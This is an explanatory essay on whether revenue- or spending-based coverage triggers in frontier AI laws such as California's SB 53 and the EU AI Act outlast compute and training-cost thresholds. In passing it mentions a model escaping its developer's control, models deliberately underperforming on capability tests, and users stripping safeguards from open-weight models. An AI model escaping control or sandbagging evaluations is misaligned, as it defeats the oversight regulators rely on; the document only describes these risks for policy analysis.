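# Whether developer-level triggers outlast compute and training-cost thresholds in frontier AI law

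## What decides which AI developers a law covers

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Few companies work near it, and lawmakers have mostly wanted to exempt the others, so each law needs a coverage trigger, the condition that decides which developers or models the duties apply to. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both have one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and lists which companies to cover among the design choices California faces in implementing the law.

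The best-known triggers are numerical thresholds, either for the computation or money used to train one model or for the size of the company. Advocates of company-based triggers claim that these will stay meaningful for longer as capable models become cheaper to build.

### Why lawmakers use stand-ins for danger

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would be nearly useless as a test of which developers a law covers, because a company deciding whether to start training cannot assess such a risk in a model that does not exist yet. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack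 or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Capability is only slightly easier to test than risk. Developers can generally measure it only after training, and good tests of general-purpose models are notoriously hard to build, as the Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out. So lawmakers have turned to another proxy, the resources that go into a model.

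*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases the case for regulating by training computation on a chain of correlations. More computation in training tends to lower a model's loss, or its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these correlations is tight, and the last is probably the loosest, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler still preferred computation to the alternatives they considered, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and with a given set of methods nobody can cut it without getting a weaker model. But they wanted it only as a first filter for deciding which developers a regulator examines, with closer tests determining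 the safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter for online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users.

A known weakness of proxy thresholds is that people change their behavior to stay below them. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI for two Washington think tanks, draw a comparison with banking. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer has the same reason to arrange its accounts to stay below a threshold that triggers an expensive duty.

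### Counting the computation

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts those numbers by exposing the model to data, in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Post-training then shapes the model through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request.

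Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The thresholds in AI laws are based on the total number of operations used in training, not on a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second and has a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations, ten times as many as 10^25, would take roughly 10,000 chips a year. A slower cluster could reach the same total by running for longer, and the law would treat the two runs alike.

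The compute total under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It excludes the computation used to answer users once the model is finished.

### Three kinds of trigger

A **compute threshold** is a trigger based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold, 10^25 operations, is the lower of the two best-known figures. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as published by the EU's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

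The threshold alone does not settle a model's classification. A provider whose model exceeds it can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Recital 111*, on the same AI Act Service Desk, describes the figure as an initial threshold, and Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

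A **training-cost threshold** is based on the cost of the computation used to train a model. The standard example is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its final version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

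A model had to meet both conditions, so the cost condition could only narrow the law's reach. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it made no difference in the short term, because any training run above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. Later, once cheaper chips had let small firms afford runs of that size, the cost condition would have exempted those firms.

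Even the short-term part may not have been right. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip rented for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. The same run could fall above or below a cost threshold depending on the assumed rental price, which is awkward for a legal test, whereas the number of operations doesn't change with rental prices.

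A **developer-level trigger**, also called an entity-based trigger, uses a property of the company, such as its yearly revenue or research spending. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue trigger. According to the California Department of Technology, which has to review the law's definitions every year, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

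Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large frontier developers must also write and publish a full framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

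SB 53 therefore has a combined trigger that uses both a model property and a company property, and revenue alone never brings a company under the law. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer and has none of these duties. The compute threshold also determines which of a covered company's models the duties apply to. Its smaller models stay outside the framework, and the law only encourages the company to report incidents that involve them. SB 53 doesn't prove that developer-level triggers work or fail on their own, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

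### What it means for a trigger to last

A trigger lasts if it still covers the right developers years later without a legislature having to rewrite it. There are at least three views on which developers are the right ones, and each gives a different test of whether a trigger has lasted.

- **The same-firms test.** The trigger keeps picking out the same small group of companies.
- **The frontier test.** The trigger keeps picking out whichever developers are at the frontier, even if their names change.
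- **The risk test.** The trigger keeps picking out the sources of the risk that the law is aimed at, wherever they are.

The frontier test and the risk test differ because the term "frontier AI" is ambiguous, as Toner and Fist noted early on. It can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a category that changes as the field advances. It can also mean any model above a set level of risk, a category that over time includes more models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist thought the first definition was a more feasible basis for regulation, though they granted that risk was the reason to regulate at all.

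California's legislature faced the same choice and wrote SB 53 to cover developers at the frontier. In the bill's opening findings, it declared a need to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The legislature thus expected that the law might one day miss some developers whose models pose such a risk.

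A law can pass the same-firms test and the frontier test but fail the risk test, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a law covers every AI developer with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. When it passes, only Alder, Birch and Cedar qualify, and they build the three most capable models. Five years later, they are still the only companies that qualify, and their models are still the best, so the law passes the first two tests. But in the fourth year, a start-up called Dogwood, with forty staff and almost no revenue, released an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Dogwood's model is two years behind Alder's but can still guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Alder's model could do that too, but Alder runs it on its own servers, blocks such requests and watches for people who try. Dogwood's users can remove any safeguards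 that came with the download. The law fails the risk test because Dogwood's revenue is too low for the law to cover it.

A steady list of covered developers is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is working. If dangerous capability spreads to more developers, a trigger that passes the risk test should cover more of them each year. Someone who cares only about the same-firms test will think the trigger is deteriorating.

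### Two ways to miss

Lawyers call a trigger under-inclusive if it leaves out a developer or model that poses the risk the law is aimed at, as the invented law left out Dogwood, and over-inclusive if it covers developers or models that do not pose that risk. When a law is enacted, the tradeoff in setting a compute threshold looks straightforward, since a lower threshold reduces the risk of under-inclusion but increases the risk of over-inclusion.

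A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, and it can end up covering developers behind the frontier while missing some at it. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler (2024), while better methods have reduced the computation needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that only the leading models exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations when a law passes. After two years at the historical rate, the largest run is sixteen times bigger. A developer with dated methods and newly cheap chips can then fall under the law by training a model that crosses 10^26 but is well behind the frontier. The law would miss a second developer whose much better methods let it build a frontier model with 6 × 10^25 operations.

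In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A threshold at that level would miss those models. The operation counts include post-training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so they are roughly the totals that SB 53 counts.

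Covering the laggard is less clearly a mistake. It is one by the frontier test, but it may not be by the risk test, because a model trained with 10^26 operations and later methods should be at least as capable as the models that first worried lawmakers. Such a model is harmless only if something else has changed, for instance if experience has shown that models of that strength do little damage, or if defences have caught up. Heim and Koessler list both among the reasons a regulator might raise a compute threshold, along with the growing burden on smaller developers, and they give algorithmic progress as a reason to lower it. If the regulator can adjust only that one number, lowering it to cover efficient developers also covers more laggards, and raising it to exempt laggards also exempts more of the efficient developers.

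## The claim that triggers based on firm size last longer

If raising or lowering a compute threshold can't fix it, a regulator could base the trigger on the company instead, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball writes about AI policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy by the time the Carnegie Endowment published the paper in July 2025. As *Trust but Verify* notes, he has since moved to OpenAI, which any plausible version of the trigger would cover.

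Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider laws that regulate uses of AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have made businesses write impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans or health care. They thought an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media. Having rejected regulation based on use, they had to choose between regulating models and companies.

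### The argument in four premises

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't number their premises, but the argument comes down to these:

1. The properties of models that predict capability change quickly.
2. The companies at the frontier, and the amounts they spend, change more slowly.
3. Legislators and regulators who are generalists can follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models.
4. The distinctive risks of frontier AI come from a developer's activities as a whole, and many of them don't belong to any single model.

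If the first three are true, a company-based trigger should need revising less often. The fourth matters because even an accurate list of frontier companies would be of little use if the danger came from somewhere else.

Their main evidence for the first premise is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Within months another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected more surprises of this kind, even if this method faded.

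They also thought that training computation would get harder to define. Legislatures would have to decide whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data, and work lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They would also have to decide what to do when a covered model discovers a better design and its developer uses it to train a second model with too few operations to cross the threshold. A legislature could settle each of these questions, but another state's legislature might settle them differently, and the same model would then be covered in one state and exempt in another.

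Some of this criticism applies only to a narrow definition of training compute. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan define it as the computation used before reinforcement learning and other post-training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so a developer can't escape its threshold merely by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But it can escape if the new mix gives the same capability with fewer total operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns of this, and concludes that simply adding the compute from the two stages could become a steadily worse proxy for capability.

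Ball and Ramakrishnan were too optimistic about compute thresholds in expecting the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed every threshold then under consideration. That would have made over-inclusion the larger worry. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that a 10^26 threshold became under-inclusive sooner than they expected, though a commenter in the thread started by backslashN pointed out that the strongest of those models may still have used more compute than that.

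The second premise has much less support. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten and describe the corporation as far older and more stable than the AI model. They offer no figures on how often the leading developers have changed or how fast their spending has grown. A trigger can also work without slow change. If every leading company's spending rose tenfold next year, a $1 billion trigger would still cover them all. It would go wrong if a leader's spending fell below $1 billion, or if dozens of companies well behind the frontier rose above it.

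The third premise seems the safest. A legislator who has never heard of reinforcement learning can understand a company's yearly spending, and the question about failed runs goes away because the money spent on them counts toward that total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and regulators supervise many banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might fail to guard a powerful algorithmic secret, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one system, even though no single model would cross a compute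 threshold.

These are good reasons for putting duties on the whole company, but they don't settle what should trigger the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could apply company-wide duties to any developer that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53's requirement that large frontier developers publish a framework is close to that design. The fourth premise supports the claim about durability only by linking two of the tests for a lasting trigger. If the risks a law targets come mainly from the companies at the frontier, a trigger that continues to cover those companies also continues to cover the risks.

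### A sample trigger, with reservations

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted illustrative statutory language that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending is useful because it would cover a well-funded newcomer before it had any spending history.

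The definition of covered research includes any activity meant to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human cognition. Some technical questions therefore remain. A company such as Google, which also builds narrower AI systems, would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count toward general-purpose models. An auditor can check the company's total spending more easily than how the company divides it between general-purpose models and other systems.

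The authors offer their proposal in an "exploratory rather than dogmatic spirit". They expect that legislators may have to modify the trigger as circumstances change, though less often than a model-based one. In their view, the dollar figure could be different, or the trigger could count only spending on computation. They also call a partly model-based trigger "well worth considering" and a possible step toward one based fully on the company. They are fairly confident that company-based regulation should play a significant role, which is a weaker claim than that it should replace compute thresholds.

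### Where the idea came from

Ball had been arguing against compute thresholds for more than a year. In spring 2024, in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he objected that computation is a cost, which developers would try to reduce even without a legal reason to. He contrasted this with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently according to their capital. Companies generally want to grow, so their ordinary goals don't push them below a threshold based on size.

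That contrast fits revenue better than it fits the research-spending trigger he later proposed. Research spending is also a cost, and a developer that could get the same model for $800 million would be unlikely to spend $1.1 billion. Competition may still push spending up if developers put every saving into a more ambitious model, but the same could then be true of computation.

The 2024 post also set out a dilemma. If regulators raise the threshold along with the frontier, the law covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less computation. Ball thought this would do little for safety. If regulators leave the threshold alone, the law eventually covers much of the industry. At the time, he proposed dropping compute thresholds as triggers for regulating models and relying on existing law, voluntary standards and better testing. He didn't yet propose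 a trigger based on the company.

That autumn, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball added that developers might split training across many data centers, which would make large runs harder for a government to detect. He still thought 10^26 was a reasonable way to describe the models the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years, but doubted it would last longer.

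### The case for keeping compute

Heim and Koessler published their defence of compute thresholds before Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, and the alternatives they examined most closely were other ways of measuring models. Much of their defence still works as a reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

A first filter doesn't have to be accurate. In their view, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A company whose model crosses the threshold might have to notify a regulator and test the model, and could drop any precautions that the tests showed to be unnecessary. Nobody has found anything special about 10^26 operations, but that is only a weak objection to using it as a first filter, because testing some harmless models wastes only a little money.

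A compute threshold rarely affects small developers, because training runs that use more compute generally cost more. It would still cover a small company that suddenly made a very large run, even if the company had no revenue and a modest research budget. The $1 billion trigger would miss that company unless its planned spending was also very large.

Regulators can also update the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggested that a government review it at least every couple of months, or use a threshold relative to the largest current model. A law might, for example, cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler expected the link between computation and risk to weaken gradually, if it weakened at all, which would leave time to adjust. But a review every couple of months would be hard for an agency with few technical staff, and Ball and Ramakrishnan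 gave the shortage of such staff as one of their main reasons for preferring a company-based trigger.

The other model-based measures that Heim and Koessler considered track risk more closely than compute does but are harder to use. A developer can make a model do badly on a capability test. "Effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in methods, requires agreement on how to measure performance, and publishing the figure could reveal a company's secrets. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies commit to common limits based partly on a newer candidate, pre-training loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pre-training loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out whatever that adds.

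Compute thresholds still have influential supporters. A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October 2026 would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The technology investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and wanted it limited to "true frontier companies". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives him some support, forecasting that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Supporters of compute as a first filter could reply that a few hundred notifications are manageable, but that would be harder to argue for a few hundred full safety programs.

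### What is left if compute stops tracking capability

A compute threshold would keep two advantages even if compute stopped tracking capability. A developer could still estimate the number of operations in advance, and a cloud provider could still check it. Small developers would also mostly remain exempt, at least until cheaper chips let them afford large training runs. But without the link to capability, the threshold would be sorting developers by what they spend on one training run, and a trigger based on yearly spending sorts them by spending more directly.

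The argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade fails because it holds only while methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler treated better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is fair to the developers, but a dangerous model below the threshold is exempt whatever its developer intended.

The first-filter argument also fails, but only for dangerous models that the filter misses. Later tests can clear harmless models that the filter caught, but nobody is required to test a model that it missed. The EU has a partial remedy in the Commission's power to designate models below its threshold, but the Commission would first have to find out that such a model was dangerous, which is the purpose the filter was supposed to serve.

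Updating a compute threshold can work if every developer's methods improve at the same rate. If all of them need a third as much computation next year for the same result, a regulator can divide the threshold by three to cover the same capability. But if methods differ widely, one company might need 3 × 10^25 operations for a model that another can't match with 3 × 10^26. Any threshold low enough to cover the first company would then also cover the second. A relative threshold might do worse than a fixed one here, because it rises whenever a developer makes a larger run, even if the best new models are coming from smaller ones.

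### The central difficulty

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is strongest if good methods make frontier models cheap to train, but that is also when small companies are most likely to build them. Ball objects to raising a compute threshold on the grounds that smaller developers would soon match the capabilities of the largest ones. This objection applies equally to a trigger that covers only the largest companies.

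The gap between the two kinds of trigger is wide. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million each, a company could pay for fourteen runs of 10^26 operations in a year and still be under $1 billion, if it had no other costs. Three invented developers show how the triggers can disagree:

| Developer | Largest run (operations) | Yearly research spending | 10^26 threshold | $1 billion trigger |
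|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a large company with very efficient methods | 5 × 10^25 | $4 billion | Exempt | Covered |
| Elm, a start-up that makes one very large run | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Covered | Exempt |
| Dogwood, a start-up that has learned Alder's methods | 5 × 10^25 | $150 million | Exempt | Exempt |

If all three have frontier models, each trigger misses two of them. The company-based trigger is better if most frontier developers look like Alder and worse if many look like Elm. Both triggers miss Dogwood, which was made possible by the same efficient methods that took Alder below the compute threshold.

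The claim can still hold if the final training run is only a small part of what a frontier model costs. Alder also pays for researchers, data, failed runs and thousands of smaller experiments. If nobody can build a frontier model without spending $1 billion a year on these, Dogwood can't exist, however cheap the final run becomes. But this has to be true of later developers as well as the first. A company that can read about a method, hire people who know it or imitate a finished model may be able to skip most of the experiments that Alder paid for.

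Or the largest companies could stay ahead. Alder could use its savings to train a stronger model by the time Dogwood reproduces this year's. The trigger would then keep passing the frontier test. Whether it also passed the risk test would depend on how much harm Dogwood's model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation may not be adequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely. They think it would still be necessary, because a main task of such a law is to gather evidence about new risks, and the companies with the most advanced systems are likely to encounter those risks first.

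The claim may still be right even if neither condition holds permanently, because it compares how long the two triggers last. The compute threshold stops covering Alder once Alder's methods improve enough, while the company-based trigger covers everyone at the frontier until Dogwood catches up. The time in between is a capability lag, the delay between one group of developers reaching a level of capability and another group matching it. If the lag is a few months, a legislature gains almost nothing by choosing the company-based trigger for its durability. A lag of several years would be longer than many AI laws go without amendment.

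## How better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken compute and cost thresholds

How soon Alder drops below the compute threshold depends on how fast its training methods improve. How soon it drops below a training-cost threshold also depends on how fast chips get cheaper. Better methods and cheaper chips both lower the cost of training a given model, but only better methods reduce the compute it needs.

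Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of capability using the methods available at the time, and hardware price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a comparison that separates gains from algorithms and hardware, using programs that determine whether a complicated logical formula can be true. Modern programs on old hardware solved about as many problems as old programs on modern hardware, so better methods had helped about as much as better machines over some twenty years.

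Cheaper chips and better training methods also benefit different developers. Almost anyone can rent newer chips once cloud companies have them, but a company that finds a better training method can keep it secret. Cheaper chips therefore mostly bring trailing developers above a compute threshold, while better methods mostly bring the leaders below it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a certain capability takes C operations to train today and costs K dollars. If efficiency improves by a factor a each year, and computation per dollar by a factor h, then after t years the same capability needs:

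- C / a^t operations
- K / (a × h)^t dollars

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The compute needed would be well below California's threshold within months, and below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, in about fifteen months.

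The right value of h depends on what the law counts. SB 1047 relied on cloud-computing prices, which can rise during a chip shortage even as chips improve. The number format also matters, because developers can train with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, which chips process faster. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the thread started by backslashN, notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, compared with twice as fast on older chips. If a law counts operations in both formats equally, a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers gets more countable operations per dollar even if the chip's price stays the same.

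This example assumes that h = 1.4, which means that computation per dollar doubles about every two years. With a = 6, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $12 million next year and $1.4 million the year after. The assumption about chips matters little when a is this high. A start-up could pay the two-year cost whether it was $1.4 million, $2.8 million (with no improvement in chips) or $0.7 million (with computation per dollar doubling every year).

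Both formulas describe a fixed capability, so they matter mainly for the risk test. They don't predict what the leading developers will train next. A developer whose methods become six times as efficient can make the same model with a sixth of the operations, or a better model with the same number. If it makes its training runs four times larger every year, in line with the historical trend, its newest models will move further above the threshold while the operations needed to match last year's capability fall below it.

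### What a cost condition changes

Suppose a law with SB 1047's two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million, passed when a run of that size cost $100 million, and h is 1.4. Five years later, the same run would cost about $19 million. A compute threshold alone would then cover a mid-sized company that wasn't trying to compete at the frontier. The cost condition would exempt that company unless its run reached about 5.4 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $100 million. In effect, the cost condition turns a fixed compute threshold into one that rises as chips get cheaper.

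The law covers a model only if it exceeds both thresholds. That suits a legislature worried about burdening ordinary developers, but the law would miss dangerous models sooner. A dangerous capability might first take 4 × 10^26 operations and $400 million, four times each threshold. If better algorithms cut the required compute sixfold each year, the compute falls below 10^26 operations after about nine months and the cost falls below $100 million after about eight. If better algorithms only halve the required compute each year, it takes two years to fall below the compute threshold, but the cost falls below its threshold in sixteen months.

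How much a cost condition weakens the law depends on whether algorithms or chips improve faster. If algorithms improve very quickly, the compute threshold fails so soon that the cost condition hardly makes things worse. If algorithmic progress slowed while chips kept improving, the cost condition would be the main reason the law failed to cover models that had become cheap to train.

A threshold based only on cost would miss them just as soon. It would also miss any very large training run done cheaply, which a compute threshold would still cover.

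### How researchers estimate efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly. They start from a scaling law, a fitted curve for how capability rises with training compute when methods stay the same. If a new model is more capable than the curve predicts for its compute, they attribute the difference to better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, from growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain.

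This approach requires a measure of capability that works across several years, but most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Ho and colleagues therefore built a statistical framework that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so they could compare two models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones, though they considered the two sets of estimates broadly consistent.

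Earlier estimates were well below sixfold. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, estimates that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Across AI tasks more generally, it finds that the requirement tends to halve about once a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that gains in other fields of computing were often equivalent to doubling computing resources every one to two years, though some fields hardly improved.

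Experiments can avoid the leftover problem by retraining old and new methods side by side. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

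That is far from 6, but the experiment measured something slightly different. It covered only pre-training and public methods, at a scale ten million times smaller than California's threshold. Still, the data result should worry anyone relying on a compute threshold to exempt only weak models. A company that downloads a better public dataset gets much of the benefit without discovering anything itself.

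Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, the highest rate in the range. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Basis for the rate | a | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
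| Patel and Han, combined gains at small scale | 1.9 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| *GATE*, AI tasks in general | 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| *GATE*, language models | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| Rumors mentioned by Davidson | 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |

To keep a threshold at the same level of capability, a regulator would have to choose one of these rows. After two years, the lowest and highest adjusted thresholds would differ by a factor of 28. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that initially required 10^26 operations would require fewer almost immediately, so the disagreement is over how much margin the law needs and how often it must be revised.

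Estimates based on benchmarks may be too high. Later models' training data may have included the test questions, or developers may have tuned the models for the tests. These estimates can also mix several kinds of progress. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in February 2025, and it scored 138 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Less than six months later, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, scored 137. Some of that improvement surely came from training the smaller model to reason before answering, and some may have come from training it on the outputs of larger models. Both effects would have to be removed to isolate the effect of better pre-training. But that distinction hardly matters for a compute threshold, since the small model has the capability either way.

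### Gains that need large training runs

In the formulas, a better method saves the same share of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested innovations from the history of language-model training and found that the savings vary with scale. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that paper showed conclusively that algorithmic progress has so far largely favored large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

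*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two simple equations for capability. In the standard one, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the other, a deliberately extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while T is larger than A.

Suppose A is 25 and a developer trains with 100 units of compute. Both equations give a capability of 2,500. If A then rises to 100, 25 units of compute are enough to reach 2,500 under the standard equation. Under the extreme one, it takes 50 units, and no further improvement in algorithms will reduce that number. A developer with 1,000 units gets the full benefit under either equation, as its capability rises fourfold, from 25,000 to 100,000.

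If progress works this way, a compute threshold would last longer than the sixfold rate suggests, because new methods would help the leading developers most and the computation needed for an older, already dangerous capability would fall more slowly. This would also support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, since Dogwood could learn all of Alder's methods and still not get the same savings.

The size of the effect depends on how a company calculates its gains. In another example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The company estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a roughly threefold efficiency gain. Davidson suggests a second calculation, in which the company applies its 2026 methods to a run of the old size. If the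 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller run, the gain is only 2.5-fold. He expects the real correction to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could cause runaway progress without more chips. A regulator with a fixed threshold needs a third calculation, of how many times fewer operations the 2026 methods need to match the 2025 model. If gains shrink with scale, that reduction is at most 2.5-fold in his example. The correction also grows over time, because the threshold stays fixed while the leading developers measure their gains on ever larger runs.

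However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past algorithmic progress may have favored large training runs partly because developers were scaling up their compute and looking for methods that work best at large scale. If so, a company that couldn't get more chips might look for and find methods that save computation on smaller runs. It wouldn't be safe to assume that small developers will always benefit little from algorithmic progress.

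### The faster fall in pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that may indicate a recent acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) discloses how well the company's models predict unseen text after pre-training, measured by log-perplexity, another name for pre-training loss. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, or piece of text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower value means better predictions.

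OpenAI measured the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the results for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

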